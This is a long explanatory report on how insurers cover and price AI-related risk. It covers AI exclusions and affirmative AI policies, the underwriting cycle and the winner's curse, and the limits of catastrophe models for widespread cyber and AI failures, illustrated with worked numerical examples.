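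The detailed results are based on very few answers. The association offered 65 scenarios and published results for the four with the most responses, none of which had more than 19. For example, 58% thought a claim for bad AI advice might reach the full policy limit, but that is about 11 responses at most. Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer because insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI when they sell a policy. This lack of information may matter more for pricing than the opinions do, because an insurer cannot charge heavy AI users more if it does not know who they are.

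### Mapping 55 threats to 26 products

Leung and colleagues examined what insurers say they cover. They listed 55 AI threats, such as invented answers, deepfake fraud and stolen training data, and compared them with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using public material such as product pages, regulatory filings and press reports. AI models helped them find sources, but people made the final decisions. Where the coders could not agree, they chose the more cautious answer.

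| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a clear or disputed position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the product names the threat or clearly includes it | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent: the product neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not relevant, or too little public evidence | 969 | – |

The study does not show that insurers cover more than half of AI risk. Its sample includes 14 products designed to cover AI but only six ordinary types of policy, and it counts a start-up's new product as much as the entire standard cyber market. The researchers also coded marketing claims, not signed contracts, and say that a stricter method would find much less affirmative cover. The study is more useful for showing which threats insurers are willing to name. Eight products cover invented answers, but none covers the losses that a foundation model failure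 could cause across many insurers' customers.

Another count shows much less coverage. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and only 13 as available. The two counts differ partly because the second includes no specialist AI products. It probably also marks as excluded some losses that the policies never covered, with or without AI. Not every policy that omits AI provides silent coverage, so the true exposure may be smaller than a list of such policies would suggest.

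### Exclusions since late 2025

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses from their policies. Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since 1 January 2026, they have been able to add three ISO exclusions for generative AI, which ISO defines broadly as a system that learns from data and can create content. CG 40 47 excludes generative AI claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies. CG 40 48 excludes only the claims for defamation and similar harms, and CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies.

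| Exclusion | Policies affected | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's three standard forms | General and product liability | Claims arising from generative AI |
| W. R. Berkley's PC 51380 | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability (claims over the management of benefit plans) | Claims involving almost any use of AI |
| Exclusions for design professionals | Professional liability for architects and engineers | Errors in AI-generated specifications, code and drawings |

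With these exclusions, the garden shop and the engineering firm could lose their cover for the units error. The shop would then have to pay the injured customer itself, and the engineering firm would have to pay its client. The factory would probably still have its fire insurance.

Berkley's wording is especially broad because it applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that an insurer might refuse a claim even if a plaintiff had only a weak argument that AI was involved. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer dispute a claim because someone used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause.

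More than 60 US insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. The groups include Chubb, Travelers and AIG. But Phillips notes that not every group that filed uses the exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to use them. ISO is also drafting exclusions for AI agents, because an agent may cause a loss through its actions rather than the content it creates.

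### Why cyber insurers are taking a different approach

Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies, according to the Reuters report *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026). QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says that customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it is developing new coverage.

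Covering AI-assisted attacks makes commercial sense because criminals increasingly use AI, and a cyber policy that excluded every such attack would soon be of little use. The law firm Browne Jacobson finds in *When AI goes off-script* that cyber policies have broadly kept pace with AI-assisted attacks when people direct them.

But what counts as "conventional" is open to dispute. If an agent causes a loss using access its owner gave it, an insurer may be able to refuse the claim without relying on an exclusion, because the loss may not meet the policy's definition of a cyber incident. Fenwick, another law firm, warns that insurers may be quietly reducing cover by narrowing such definitions. Claims Journal also reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of one model that harm many organisations, and for costly decisions by agents that were working as designed.

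Insurers can also limit a risk without excluding it. Life Insurance International describes draft wording from Beazley and QBE, first reported by the *Financial Times*, that would cap payments for specified AI losses at about 10% of a policy's value. Under that cap, the American manufacturer with $120 million of cyber cover would have about $12 million for those losses. Beazley said it was still developing the wording and had not added it to any active policy. QBE said it was not retreating from AI risks and was adding protection for specific new exposures. The insurers could adopt the cap and still keep their promise to cover conventional attacks if the cap applied only to other AI losses.

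### Policies that name AI

A small market for affirmative coverage is developing. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a measure of an AI system's performance, such as its error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse than promised. Armilla covers invented answers, poor performance and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million of coverage for failures of AI agents.

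PYMNTS reports in *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* that standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums ranging from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Even the highest limit is less than half the $120 million of cyber cover that a large US company typically buys.

Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies. CFC, a specialist insurer, did so for seven of its product lines in June 2026. AXA XL began offering an AI addition to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A company that only uses a service such as ChatGPT does not qualify, so the addition would not help most victims of the units error.

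Insurers do not always name the threats that occur most often. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared their 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's performance, for which the study found no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records may miss declines that companies notice and fix privately, so covering them may still be useful.

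Naming AI in a policy lets an insurer count and charge for the risk, but many claims could still arrive at once. If 20 customers use the same model and each has a $50 million policy, one faulty update could cost the insurer up to $1 billion. An insurer could exclude failures by the model's provider, but would then have to show that the update, not the customer's own settings, caused the loss. Trout and colleagues warn that showing this is often impossible without detailed technical logs.

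## Why competition can push prices down while risk rises

An insurer can name AI in a policy, estimate the losses carefully and still be unable to charge enough, because a competitor may offer the same cover for less. The lowest price competitors will accept depends heavily on how much capital they have available, so insurance prices tend to fall for several years and then jump. Insurers call this pattern the underwriting cycle.

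### How the cycle works

In years with few large claims, insurers and reinsurers make good profits and their capital grows. They want to earn a return on the extra capital by selling more cover, but customers' demand grows slowly, so they compete for each other's business by lowering rates, offering higher limits or dropping exclusions. This period is called a soft market, and it can last until large losses use up capital. The remaining insurers then have less capital to put at risk while customers still want cover, so rates jump. High profits rebuild the capital, and prices begin to fall again.

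Rates can fall in a soft market even if everyone knows the danger is growing. The insurer in the first pricing example needed a premium of $23 million, including $8 million for capital at 8% a year. Suppose AI doubles the yearly chance of the shared flaw from 1% to 2%, while investors with money to spare accept a 4% return instead of 8%. The expected loss rises from $11 million to $12 million, the capital charge falls to $4 million, and expenses stay at $4 million. The premium therefore falls 13%, to $20 million.

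The price in this example would be too low only if competition pushed it below $20 million, or if investors accepted 4% because they had underestimated the risk.

Looser terms are harder to see than lower rates. S&P Global Ratings reports that competition has led some insurers to cover income a customer loses when a supplier or service provider has a cyber incident. A customer whose policy used to cover only its own network may now be able to claim when a cloud company fails, at the same time as thousands of other customers. Such a policy adds accumulation risk even if its price has not changed. The insurer Arch Group's diagram of the cycle shows loose terms and unrealistic prices together, shortly before losses force insurers to go "back to basics".

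### Why prices jump after losses

If insurers could always raise new capital cheaply, a past disaster would not affect the price of future cover unless it changed people's estimate of the risk. Investors would replace the lost money, and competition would keep the price close to expected costs plus a reasonable return. Some economists who held this view thought the cycle in insurance prices was largely an illusion caused by slow regulation and accounting.

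*The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (Winter, 1994) and *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994) develop a different explanation, the capacity-constraint theory. Raising outside capital can be expensive after a bad year, for example because investors may suspect that a company asking for money has worse losses than it admits. Insurers therefore sell less cover at higher prices until their profits rebuild their capital.

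If the cycle is an accounting illusion, insurers' margins should have no systematic relationship with the amount of capital in the industry. If capital is the constraint, margins should be high when capital is scarce. *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994) found support for the second prediction in industry data from 1949 to 1990. *Capacity Constraints and the Dynamics of Underwriting Profits* (Higgins and Thistle, 2000) studied 1934 to 1993 and found a cycle only in periods when capacity was restricted.

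Other evidence fits the theory less well. Gron and Lucas found in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles* that, as the theory predicts, insurers raised little outside money compared with their losses and seemed to rely on future profits instead. But stock markets did not react unusually badly when insurers issued shares, so it is unclear why insurers did not issue more.

The theory also explains the sharp rise in prices better than the fall before it. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, note that Gron found capital had little effect on price changes in soft markets, and that Winter's results did not fit the early 1980s. This weakness matters for AI risk, where the worry is that prices will fall too far. The theory does not imply that soft markets last a set length of time, either. *The Dynamics of Insurance Prices* (2016) presents a model in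 which prices reverse when the industry's capital reaches certain limits, rather than on a regular cycle. If that is right, three years of falling prices do not mean that a rise is due.

### What a hurricane can do to the price of cyber cover

After a hurricane, reinsurance prices may rise because reinsurers have lost capital or because everyone has learned that hurricanes are worse than previously thought. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, found a way to distinguish the two. A hurricane in Florida should not change anyone's estimate of earthquake losses in California. If earthquake cover also becomes more expensive, it is probably because the same capital backed both risks.

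Froot and O'Connell studied reinsurance contracts brokered by Guy Carpenter from 1970 to 1994. After allowing for how exposed each contract was to the type of disaster that occurred, they found that a $10 billion catastrophe raised average prices by 19% to 40%. It also reduced the amount of reinsurance that insurers bought by 5% to 16%. Prices in 1993, the year after Hurricane Andrew, were five to seven times their historical average. They concluded that lost capital mattered more than changed beliefs, though they could not measure those beliefs directly and had contracts from only one broker.

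The same reasoning applies to cyber cover, because large reinsurers use the same capital for storms and cyberattacks. A severe hurricane season could make cyber reinsurance more expensive, and a mild one could make it cheaper, although neither changes the risk from AI. The recent mild years may be lowering cyber reinsurance prices in this way. *Global Reinsurance Pricing to Remain Under Pressure Through 2027* (Bender, 2026) attributes the downward pressure on reinsurance prices overall to plentiful capital and lower-than-expected catastrophe losses.

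Catastrophe prices often start well above the expected loss, so a large fall does not prove they are now too low. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) examines a 1997 hurricane bond for the insurer USAA that paid investors 9.1 times the modelled expected loss. Froot thought that expensive capital and reinsurers' market power best explained such prices. Competition that reduced either could bring prices closer to a fair level.

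### The soft market of 2026

Reinsurers now have more capital than ever. According to Insurance Business's *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re put the total at nearly $688 billion in mid-2026, up 5% in six months. Aon, another broker, counted $790 billion at the end of March using a broader definition. A group of reinsurers that Gallagher Re follows earned a 19.9% return on equity in the first half of the year, the second-best half-year result in a decade.

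The table separates rates from total premiums and cyber from property. The first two figures come from Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026), the third from Araullo's *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns*, and the fourth from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). The reinsurance figures are Gallagher Re's, reported for cyber in Brooke and Burn's *2026 update to the Gallagher Re Cyber Risk Adjusted Rating (RAR) Index* (2026) and for property by Dyson (2026).

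| Market | Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurance | Rate | 2025 | −13% |
| Cyber insurance | Rate | 2026, up to October | About −5% |
| International cyber insurance | Rate | Since the end of 2023 | −43% |
| US cyber insurance | Total premium | 2025 | +3.5% |
| Cyber reinsurance (aggregate excess of loss) | Rate, adjusted for risk | 1 January 2026 | −32% |
| Property catastrophe reinsurance | Rate | 1 January 2026 | −15% |

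Brooke and Burn attribute the 32% drop in the price of aggregate (whole-year) cover to an oversupply of capacity. Gallagher Re adjusts this figure for its own estimate of how the underlying risk has changed. If that estimate missed some of the danger from AI, the price fell by more than 32% relative to the true risk.

Reinsurers also made concessions that a rate index may not fully show. *Gallagher Re First View* reports that some accepted lower attachment points in January 2026. A reinsurer that charges the same price for a layer starting at $400 million instead of $500 million has in effect cut its price. Reinsurers also paid higher ceding commissions on quota shares, returning more of the premium to the insurer.

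In the US, insurers collected $9.46 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, up from $9.14 billion. If US rates fell by the 13% in the table, insurers sold about 19% more cover for 3.5% more money. Their potential losses from a shared failure could therefore have grown much more than their premiums.

### What the loss ratio shows

Hinton cites figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, showing that US insurers' cyber loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. That was the highest since the wave of ransomware attacks during the pandemic. An 8% drop in the average price of cover would produce the whole increase even if customers were no more likely to claim, so AI need not be the cause. Rates fell by more than 8% in 2025, although some of the year's premiums came from policies sold earlier at higher rates.

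Large companies' claims did become more expensive. According to figures from the insurer Chubb, cited by the NAIC, companies with at least $1 billion in revenue made about 10 claims per 100 policies, down from 15 in 2024. But their average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per policy rose by about a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. Smaller companies' claims became cheaper on average. Loss ratios also varied widely among insurers. Starr's was below 4%, while Berkshire Hathaway's was 88%.

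A 53% loss ratio still leaves room for expenses and profit. Insurers often look at the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses, divided by premiums. When it exceeds 100%, they lose money before counting investment income. Araullo reports that the specialist underwriter DUAL expects the US cyber market to pass that level by 2027.

For a risk with an extreme tail, a combined ratio of 100% is too high a warning line, because the premium can be inadequate even when the ratio is well below it. Suppose competition forces the insurer in the first pricing example to cut its $23 million premium by 20%, to $18.4 million, while the risk and the 8% cost of capital stay the same. In a year without the shared flaw, the insurer pays $10 million in claims and $4 million in expenses. Its combined ratio is 76%, which looks excellent, but the premium is $4.6 million below what the risk requires.

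Past results may also look better than they were. According to *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Hemenway, 2026), the rating agency AM Best sees signs that earlier US cyber policies could eventually cost insurers more than they have estimated. Third-party claims have increased, and lawsuits can take much longer to settle than claims for a customer's own recovery costs. An insurer may therefore sell several more years of policies before it learns that the first year was unprofitable.

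### Whether prices are about to rise

US cyber rates have stopped falling, at least for now. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in September that they were still declining but might be near their floor. By December, S&P had found that they levelled off after 13 quarterly declines (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). S&P thought US rates might rise in the second half of 2027 but expected continued pressure on rates in Europe. The NAIC counted only eight straight quarterly declines up to early 2026, probably because it used a different price index.

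Reinsurance prices may keep falling after insurance prices have levelled off. Gallagher Re expects the January 2027 renewals to favour buyers, and Bender expects continued pressure on reinsurance prices and terms through 2027. Cheap reinsurance would make it easier for an insurer to undercut competitors that want to raise their rates. Bender still expects reinsurers to cover their cost of capital if disaster losses stay within their annual budgets, a condition that excludes years in which one AI failure affects thousands of customers.

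Forecasts of a turning point have been wrong before. Araullo reports that S&P predicted a 15% to 20% rise in cyber premiums in 2026. That forecast now looks far too high, because rates have kept falling and worldwide premiums have grown only about 5% a year since 2022.

A widely publicised incident does not necessarily end a soft market. Executives interviewed by Snape in *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing* described recent cloud outages and the failure of CrowdStrike's security software as "near misses". These events disrupted many businesses, but the resulting claims were too small to leave insurers short of capital. Adrien Robinson of the insurer The Hartford thought prices seemed "a little disconnected" from the risk. The capacity-constraint theory suggests they could stay that way until there is a large loss, unless insurers change their estimates first.

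### The lowest bidder wins

Competition can produce a price that is too low even when insurers' estimates are right on average. Suppose a policy will cost an insurer $20,000, but nobody knows this. Three insurers make independent estimates, each equally likely to be $15,000, $20,000 or $25,000, and each offers cover at its own estimate. The customer chooses the cheapest offer. There is a 70% chance that at least one insurer offers $15,000, and the average winning price is about $16,700. The insurer that wins tends to be the one that underestimated the risk most, a problem called the winner's curse.

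The GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), a report by British actuaries, uses a similar example to show that competition and uncertainty both make the problem worse.

| Insurers bidding | Possible estimates | Average winning price | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 to $25,000 | $16,700 | $3,300 |
| 5 | $15,000 to $25,000 | $15,700 | $4,300 |
| 3 | $10,000 to $30,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |

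The third case is closest to a new AI risk, because insurers have few past claims to go on and their estimates can differ widely. More insurers are also entering the cyber market. Araullo reports that a new syndicate at Lloyd's of London and two managing general agents, which sell policies backed by insurers' capital, launched cyber businesses in the first quarter of 2026.

An insurer can protect itself by assuming that a winning bid is probably too low. If all three insurers in the first case added $3,300 to their estimates, the average winning price would be about right. But if only one did so, it would sell few policies, and its competitors would keep undercharging.

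The example also assumes that the insurers' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same catastrophe model, their bids will be closer together and the winner's curse will be weaker, but the bids may all be too low by the same amount.

### Losses that owners will never pay

The winner's curse leads insurers to underprice risk by mistake. Their owners may also have a financial reason to ignore the worst losses, because by law they can lose no more than they invested.

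Suppose an insurer has $100 million of capital and 1,000 customers that use the same AI model. Each year there is a 0.4% chance that the model fails and causes $500 million in claims.

- The average cost of the claims is 0.4% × $500 million, or $2 million a year.
- The owners can lose only $100 million, so their average loss is $0.4 million a year.
- The remaining $1.6 million falls on customers whose claims go unpaid, or on whoever rescues them.

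An insurer that considers only its owners' losses can charge $1,600 less per policy than one that charges for the full average cost of $2 million a year. Its owners will benefit from the extra business in 249 years out of 250. If the possible loss doubles to $1 billion as customers make more use of the model, the average cost rises to $4 million a year, but the owners' share is still only $0.4 million, so they have no financial reason to raise the price.

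Capital rules may not correct this. Solvency II requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, so an insurer may need little or no extra capital for a 1-in-250-year failure, whether it would cost $500 million or $1 billion.

Having some cutoff is reasonable. To pay the full $500 million, the insurer would need another $400 million of capital. At 8% a year, this would cost $32 million annually to prevent unpaid claims that average $1.6 million a year, and few customers would want to pay for that. But the cutoff becomes more dangerous when AI makes losses beyond it larger or more likely, because neither the capital requirement nor the price has to change until the loss is likely enough to fall within the cutoff.

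Annual bonuses can have a similar effect on employees. If a bonus depends on one year's profit, an underwriter who ignores the 1-in-250-year model failure has a 99.6% chance of avoiding any loss from it that year, and a 96% chance over ten years. Companies can delay bonuses or take them back, but few people stay in a job long enough to see such a loss.

Customers also have less reason to pay extra for a safer insurer if they believe that the government or an industry fund will pay their claims when their insurer fails. Harrington argues that such guarantees make insurers more likely to fail, because charging each insurer accurately for the risk it creates is probably not feasible.

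### Evidence from the 1980s

Harrington and Danzon tested whether honest mistakes or limited liability better explained low prices in US general liability insurance from 1980 to 1982. Premiums then rose sharply in 1985 and 1986 as old claims proved more expensive than insurers had reported.

Insurers that charged too little should have grown quickly and later had to raise their estimates of claim costs. Harrington and Danzon found that faster-growing insurers did have to raise their estimates more. If the winner's curse was responsible, the pattern should have been strongest among inexperienced insurers, but it generally was not.

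The evidence fit the limited-liability explanation better. The pattern was stronger among insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers, which can make a thinly capitalised company look safer to supervisors. It was weaker among mutual insurers, which have no outside shareholders to benefit from a gamble. The study also found that claims had surprised the whole industry, so not all of the low prices were deliberate.

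These results don't rule out a winner's curse in AI insurance. In the 1980s some insurers had much more experience with liability claims than others, whereas today hardly anyone has experience with a widespread AI failure. Buying a lot of reinsurance is also only an indirect sign of recklessness, because a careful insurer may do the same.

US cyber customers probably have more reason to care about an insurer's financial strength than liability customers did. Hinton reports that surplus lines insurers, which face lighter rules on prices and policy wording, collect about 72% of US cyber premiums. State guaranty funds generally do not protect these insurers' customers if the insurer fails, although customers may still hope for federal help after a national disaster.

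### What restrains price-cutting

When a successful insurer fails, its owners lose both its capital and its franchise value, which consists of its reputation and the profits it expects from loyal customers. Suppose the insurer with $100 million of capital also has a franchise value of $300 million. Its owners would lose $400 million in the model failure, an average of $1.6 million a year. That is much closer to the full cost of $2 million, so they have far less reason to ignore the danger. But if the possible claims doubled to $1 billion, the owners' average loss would still be $1.6 million, while the full cost would rise to $4 million.

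Record capital also weakens insurers' incentive to take risks that could leave customers' claims unpaid, even though it intensifies competition. If the owners had $300 million invested instead of $100 million, they would bear more of the loss themselves. An industry with plenty of capital may still charge less for AI risk because its investors accept lower returns.

Ratings reinforce this caution. Insurers want reinsurers that will be able to pay after a disaster, so a downgraded reinsurer can lose business long before it runs out of money. Bender reports that the large reinsurers S&P follows have an average rating at the upper end of its "A" category. Supervisors have also become stricter since the 1980s, when insurers' failures helped lead US states to develop risk-based capital requirements. Some insurers, such as Beazley, set themselves a stricter standard than the rules require.

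These restraints depend on whether rating agencies and supervisors can see the danger, and they work best on companies that expect to operate for decades. A new managing general agent has little franchise value and earns commission on the policies it sells, while the insurers behind it bear most of the losses. Reputation may also matter less if one event bankrupts many insurers, because customers will have few better-run companies to choose from.

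Even a careful insurer may cut its prices to match a reckless competitor's. Harrington and Danzon explain that it may accept a temporary loss of profit to keep customers it has spent years attracting, as long as the premium covers the direct cost of serving them. A few reckless insurers can therefore lower prices across the market for a time. Some insurers will refuse to follow, as Beazley did when it reduced its cyber business in 2025, but the customers they give up may move to insurers that charge less for the same risk.

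## What catastrophe models can and cannot say about AI losses

An insurer that refuses to match a competitor's price needs an estimate of the right price. Past claims are a fair guide to ordinary losses, but they include nothing like the disaster the insurer fears most. To price that risk, insurers usually turn to catastrophe models from specialist firms. Currat and colleagues count three major vendors in cyber insurance, and Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) compares the three longest-established models, from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's.

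### From a list of events to a loss curve

A catastrophe model starts with a list of possible events. For each one, the modeller estimates how often it would happen, how many insured companies it would hit and how much each would lose. The model then applies the terms of every policy, such as the deductible and the limit, to work out what the insurer would pay. Simulating many years this way produces a loss curve, which gives the insurer's chance of losing more than any chosen amount in a year.

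Real models simulate large numbers of events, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies.

| Event | Yearly chance | Customers with a claim | Average payment | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long cloud outage | 2% | 3,000 | $60,000 | $180 million |
| Ransomware through common software | 1% | 800 | $500,000 | $400 million |
| Self-spreading malware | 0.3% | 2,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 billion |

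If we ignore the small chance of two events in one year, the insurer has a 0.3% chance of losing $1.2 billion, a 1.3% chance of losing at least $400 million and a 3.3% chance of losing at least $180 million. Its 1-in-200 loss is $400 million, because only the malware would cause a larger loss, and its chance is below 0.5%.

If the malware's true chance is 0.6% rather than 0.3%, the average yearly loss rises from $11.2 million to $14.8 million, but the 1-in-200 loss triples to $1.2 billion. Nobody could detect that difference in a few decades of claims, yet it determines how much capital the insurer needs.

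### What the numbers rest on

Hurricane models have the same parts, but much better data for most of them.

| Part of the model | Hurricane | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| List of events | Storm tracks and strengths, from more than a century of records | Scenarios that analysts write from past attacks and threat intelligence |
| Yearly frequency | Counts of past storms, with adjustments for climate | Largely expert judgement |
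| Companies affected | Buildings in the storm's path | Users of the same software or supplier, as far as anyone can identify them |
| Loss per company | Engineering studies and many past claims | Claims from smaller attacks, and expert estimates for large ones |
| Policy terms | Wording that insurers have applied after many disasters | Wording that varies more, some of it untested in court |

Green (2026), in *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?*, points to how much experience is available for natural disasters. Modellers can compare their estimates with new claims every year, but insurers and brokers still rely on outsiders to explain what the models' results mean.

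Cyber modellers have to ask experts instead. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* describes a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts about widespread malware and cloud outages, which Munich Re and CyberCube conducted because data on some of the questions were limited or did not exist. Insurance Business' *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* reports one result: losing its most important cloud provider for a day would cost a company about 1% of its annual revenue, or nearly four days' revenue. That estimate may be right, since a company also has to clear the backlog and repair its systems, but a modeller who used 0.5% would halve the loss before policy terms.

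Insurance Edge (2025) reported that the survey added credibility to CyberCube's forecasts. The survey can add only a little, because experts and modellers have studied the same past attacks and their agreement may come from shared blind spots.

### Where AI breaks the method

According to Artemis, CyberCube said in April 2026 that insurers treated AI as a "force multiplier" for familiar losses rather than a separate class of risk. In a catastrophe model, that means keeping the same list of events and raising the frequency of some of them. This is reasonable for AI-assisted attacks, but it assumes that modelers know how much to raise those frequencies.

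A frequency can also change while a policy is in force. If an event has a yearly rate of 1% in January and a new AI tool triples that rate in July, the chance of the event during a calendar-year policy is about 2%, twice the model's estimate when the insurer set the price. Hurricane frequencies also change, but ocean warming shifts them over decades, while a software release might change the frequency of AI losses within weeks. Currat and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, compared with two for its predecessor.

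A modeller can't work out from such a test how many more attacks will succeed. Weiss, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos would be able to attack well-defended systems. Weiss suggests that actuaries consider revisiting the frequencies in their catastrophe models, but gives no new figure.

CyberCube's model has a "High" setting for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less restrained. The company's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) suggested that both conditions might now hold. The setting lets an insurer see what a worse year would look like, but someone has to decide when to use it, and any revision affects only policies sold afterwards.

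CyberCube also published the odds that more frequent or more costly attacks will push an insurer's loss ratio above plan. Its model gives a 25% chance of a 10-point rise, a 10% chance of a 20-point rise and a chance in the low single digits of a 30-point rise. US insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, when ransomware spread. If the yearly chance of such a rise is 3%, the chance of at least one in a decade is about one in four, so 2019 is consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it.

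Unlike hurricanes, attackers seek out weak targets and adapt to defences. Guy Carpenter describes how companies improved their security until fewer of them needed to pay criminals to unlock their files. Criminals responded by stealing data and threatening to publish it. By the third quarter of 2023, more than 90% of ransomware incidents in claims involved stolen data, and the modelling firms had to change their estimates of the number of victims and the cost to each.

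AI could make these changes faster. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes a criminal who used AI in early 2026 to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries. AI helped the attacker find firewalls with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves, so a model that treated every fully patched firewall as safe would have missed them.

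Insurers also know too little about what their customers depend on. A property insurer has the address of every building it covers. A cyber insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that it uses Claude, but Laux and colleagues point out that the scan does not show what Claude is used for. The insurer can ask, but the answer may be out of date within months.

Even the customer may not know which software it depends on, as the PHP flaws of October 2026 illustrate. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) cites CyberCube's estimate that about 70% of websites run on PHP. PHP is also built into products whose owners may not know it is there and cannot fix it themselves. Attempts to exploit the flaws surged within hours of the fixes' release and soon ran into the millions.

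Even a perfect cyber model would miss part of the loss from an AI error, because vendors built these models for cyber policies and the error can also lead to claims on several other kinds of policy. Many AI errors also involve no attacker, and Guy Carpenter found in early 2025 that vendors offered little modelling of accidental failures.

### What near misses can teach

Modellers have no catastrophe to study, so they use smaller events that might have become one. The estimates below come from Guy Carpenter and Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*.

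| Event | Reach | Estimated insured or industry loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry malware, 2017 | – | $50–60 million |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | – | More than $3 billion, mostly on policies with silent coverage |
| MOVEit, file transfer software, May 2023 | About 2,620 organisations | About $500 million (preliminary) |
| Change Healthcare, a medical payments platform, February 2024 | About 63,000 organisations | About $50 million (preliminary) |
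| CDK, software for car dealers, June 2024 | About 15,000 organisations | – |
| CrowdStrike, security software, July 2024 | More than 8 million computers | Several hundred million dollars to $1.5 billion |

The number of organisations affected by a cyberattack is a poor guide to insured losses. The Change Healthcare attack affected 24 times as many organisations as the MOVEit attack but cost insurers about a tenth as much. Many of those organisations may have had no cyber insurance, or losses too small to claim. The CDK attack is a limited guide to AI losses for a different reason: it mainly disrupted one industry, while a failure at an AI provider might disrupt several.

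CrowdStrike accidentally caused its outage with a faulty update. The outage cost insurers less than they had feared because 90% of systems were working again within 12 hours, roughly the waiting period before policies paid for lost income. Guy Carpenter takes this as evidence that companies have become more resilient.

Modellers can start from a real event and change a detail, such as how long recovery took, to estimate what the losses would have been. Currat and colleagues call this counterfactual analysis. Suppose an outage costs a company $100,000 an hour and its policy has a ten-hour waiting period. If the outage lasts 12 hours, the insurer pays $200,000. If it lasts 24 hours, the insurer pays $1.4 million, seven times as much. Insurers' losses from CrowdStrike were modest, but they could be much larger in the next outage if recovery is slower, as it might be if an attacker were trying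 to prevent it.

The analysis cannot estimate the probability of the longer outage. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, each had a significant outage in 2025, and Weiss counts outages at Amazon and Microsoft among recent near misses. If outages continue at three a year and one in 100 becomes a catastrophe, a catastrophe would occur in about 3% of years. If only one in 1,000 does, the figure is 0.3%. Three outages are too few to determine which rate is right, and the expected loss is ten times higher at the first rate than at the second.

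### Published estimates of an extreme loss

The published figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The 2019 estimates come from a study summarised in Insurance Journal's *When Billion Dollar Cyber Losses Strike* (2019). The 2023 figures come from Guy Carpenter's earlier comparison, reported by Carrier Management (2023), and the 2025 figures come from *Behind the Firewall*.

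| Published | What it covers | 1-in-50 loss | 1-in-100 loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | US cyber insurance, one model | – | $14.6 billion | More than $16 billion |
| June 2023 | Worldwide cyber insurance, three models | $5.5–24.4 billion | – | $15.6–33.4 billion |
| February 2025 | Worldwide cyber insurance, three models | $6.7–24.9 billion | – | $20.1–45.6 billion |

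The 2019 figures are annual totals, which could include more than one event (CyberCube and Guy Carpenter, 2019). They rise very little between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-200 levels. The study had only 23 scenarios, and one of the costliest was a long outage at a leading cloud provider, at $14.3 billion. The figures probably level off because no other scenario was much worse.

Between the 2023 and 2025 studies, Guy Carpenter's estimate of worldwide premiums rose by about 19%, from $14 billion to $16.6 billion. Its estimate of the 1-in-200 loss rose by 29% at the low end and 37% at the high end, although no catastrophe had occurred. Guy Carpenter attributes the increase to new versions of the models and to large companies buying more cover with lower deductibles. Both studies predate Mythos, so neither reflects the AI systems that worry insurers now.

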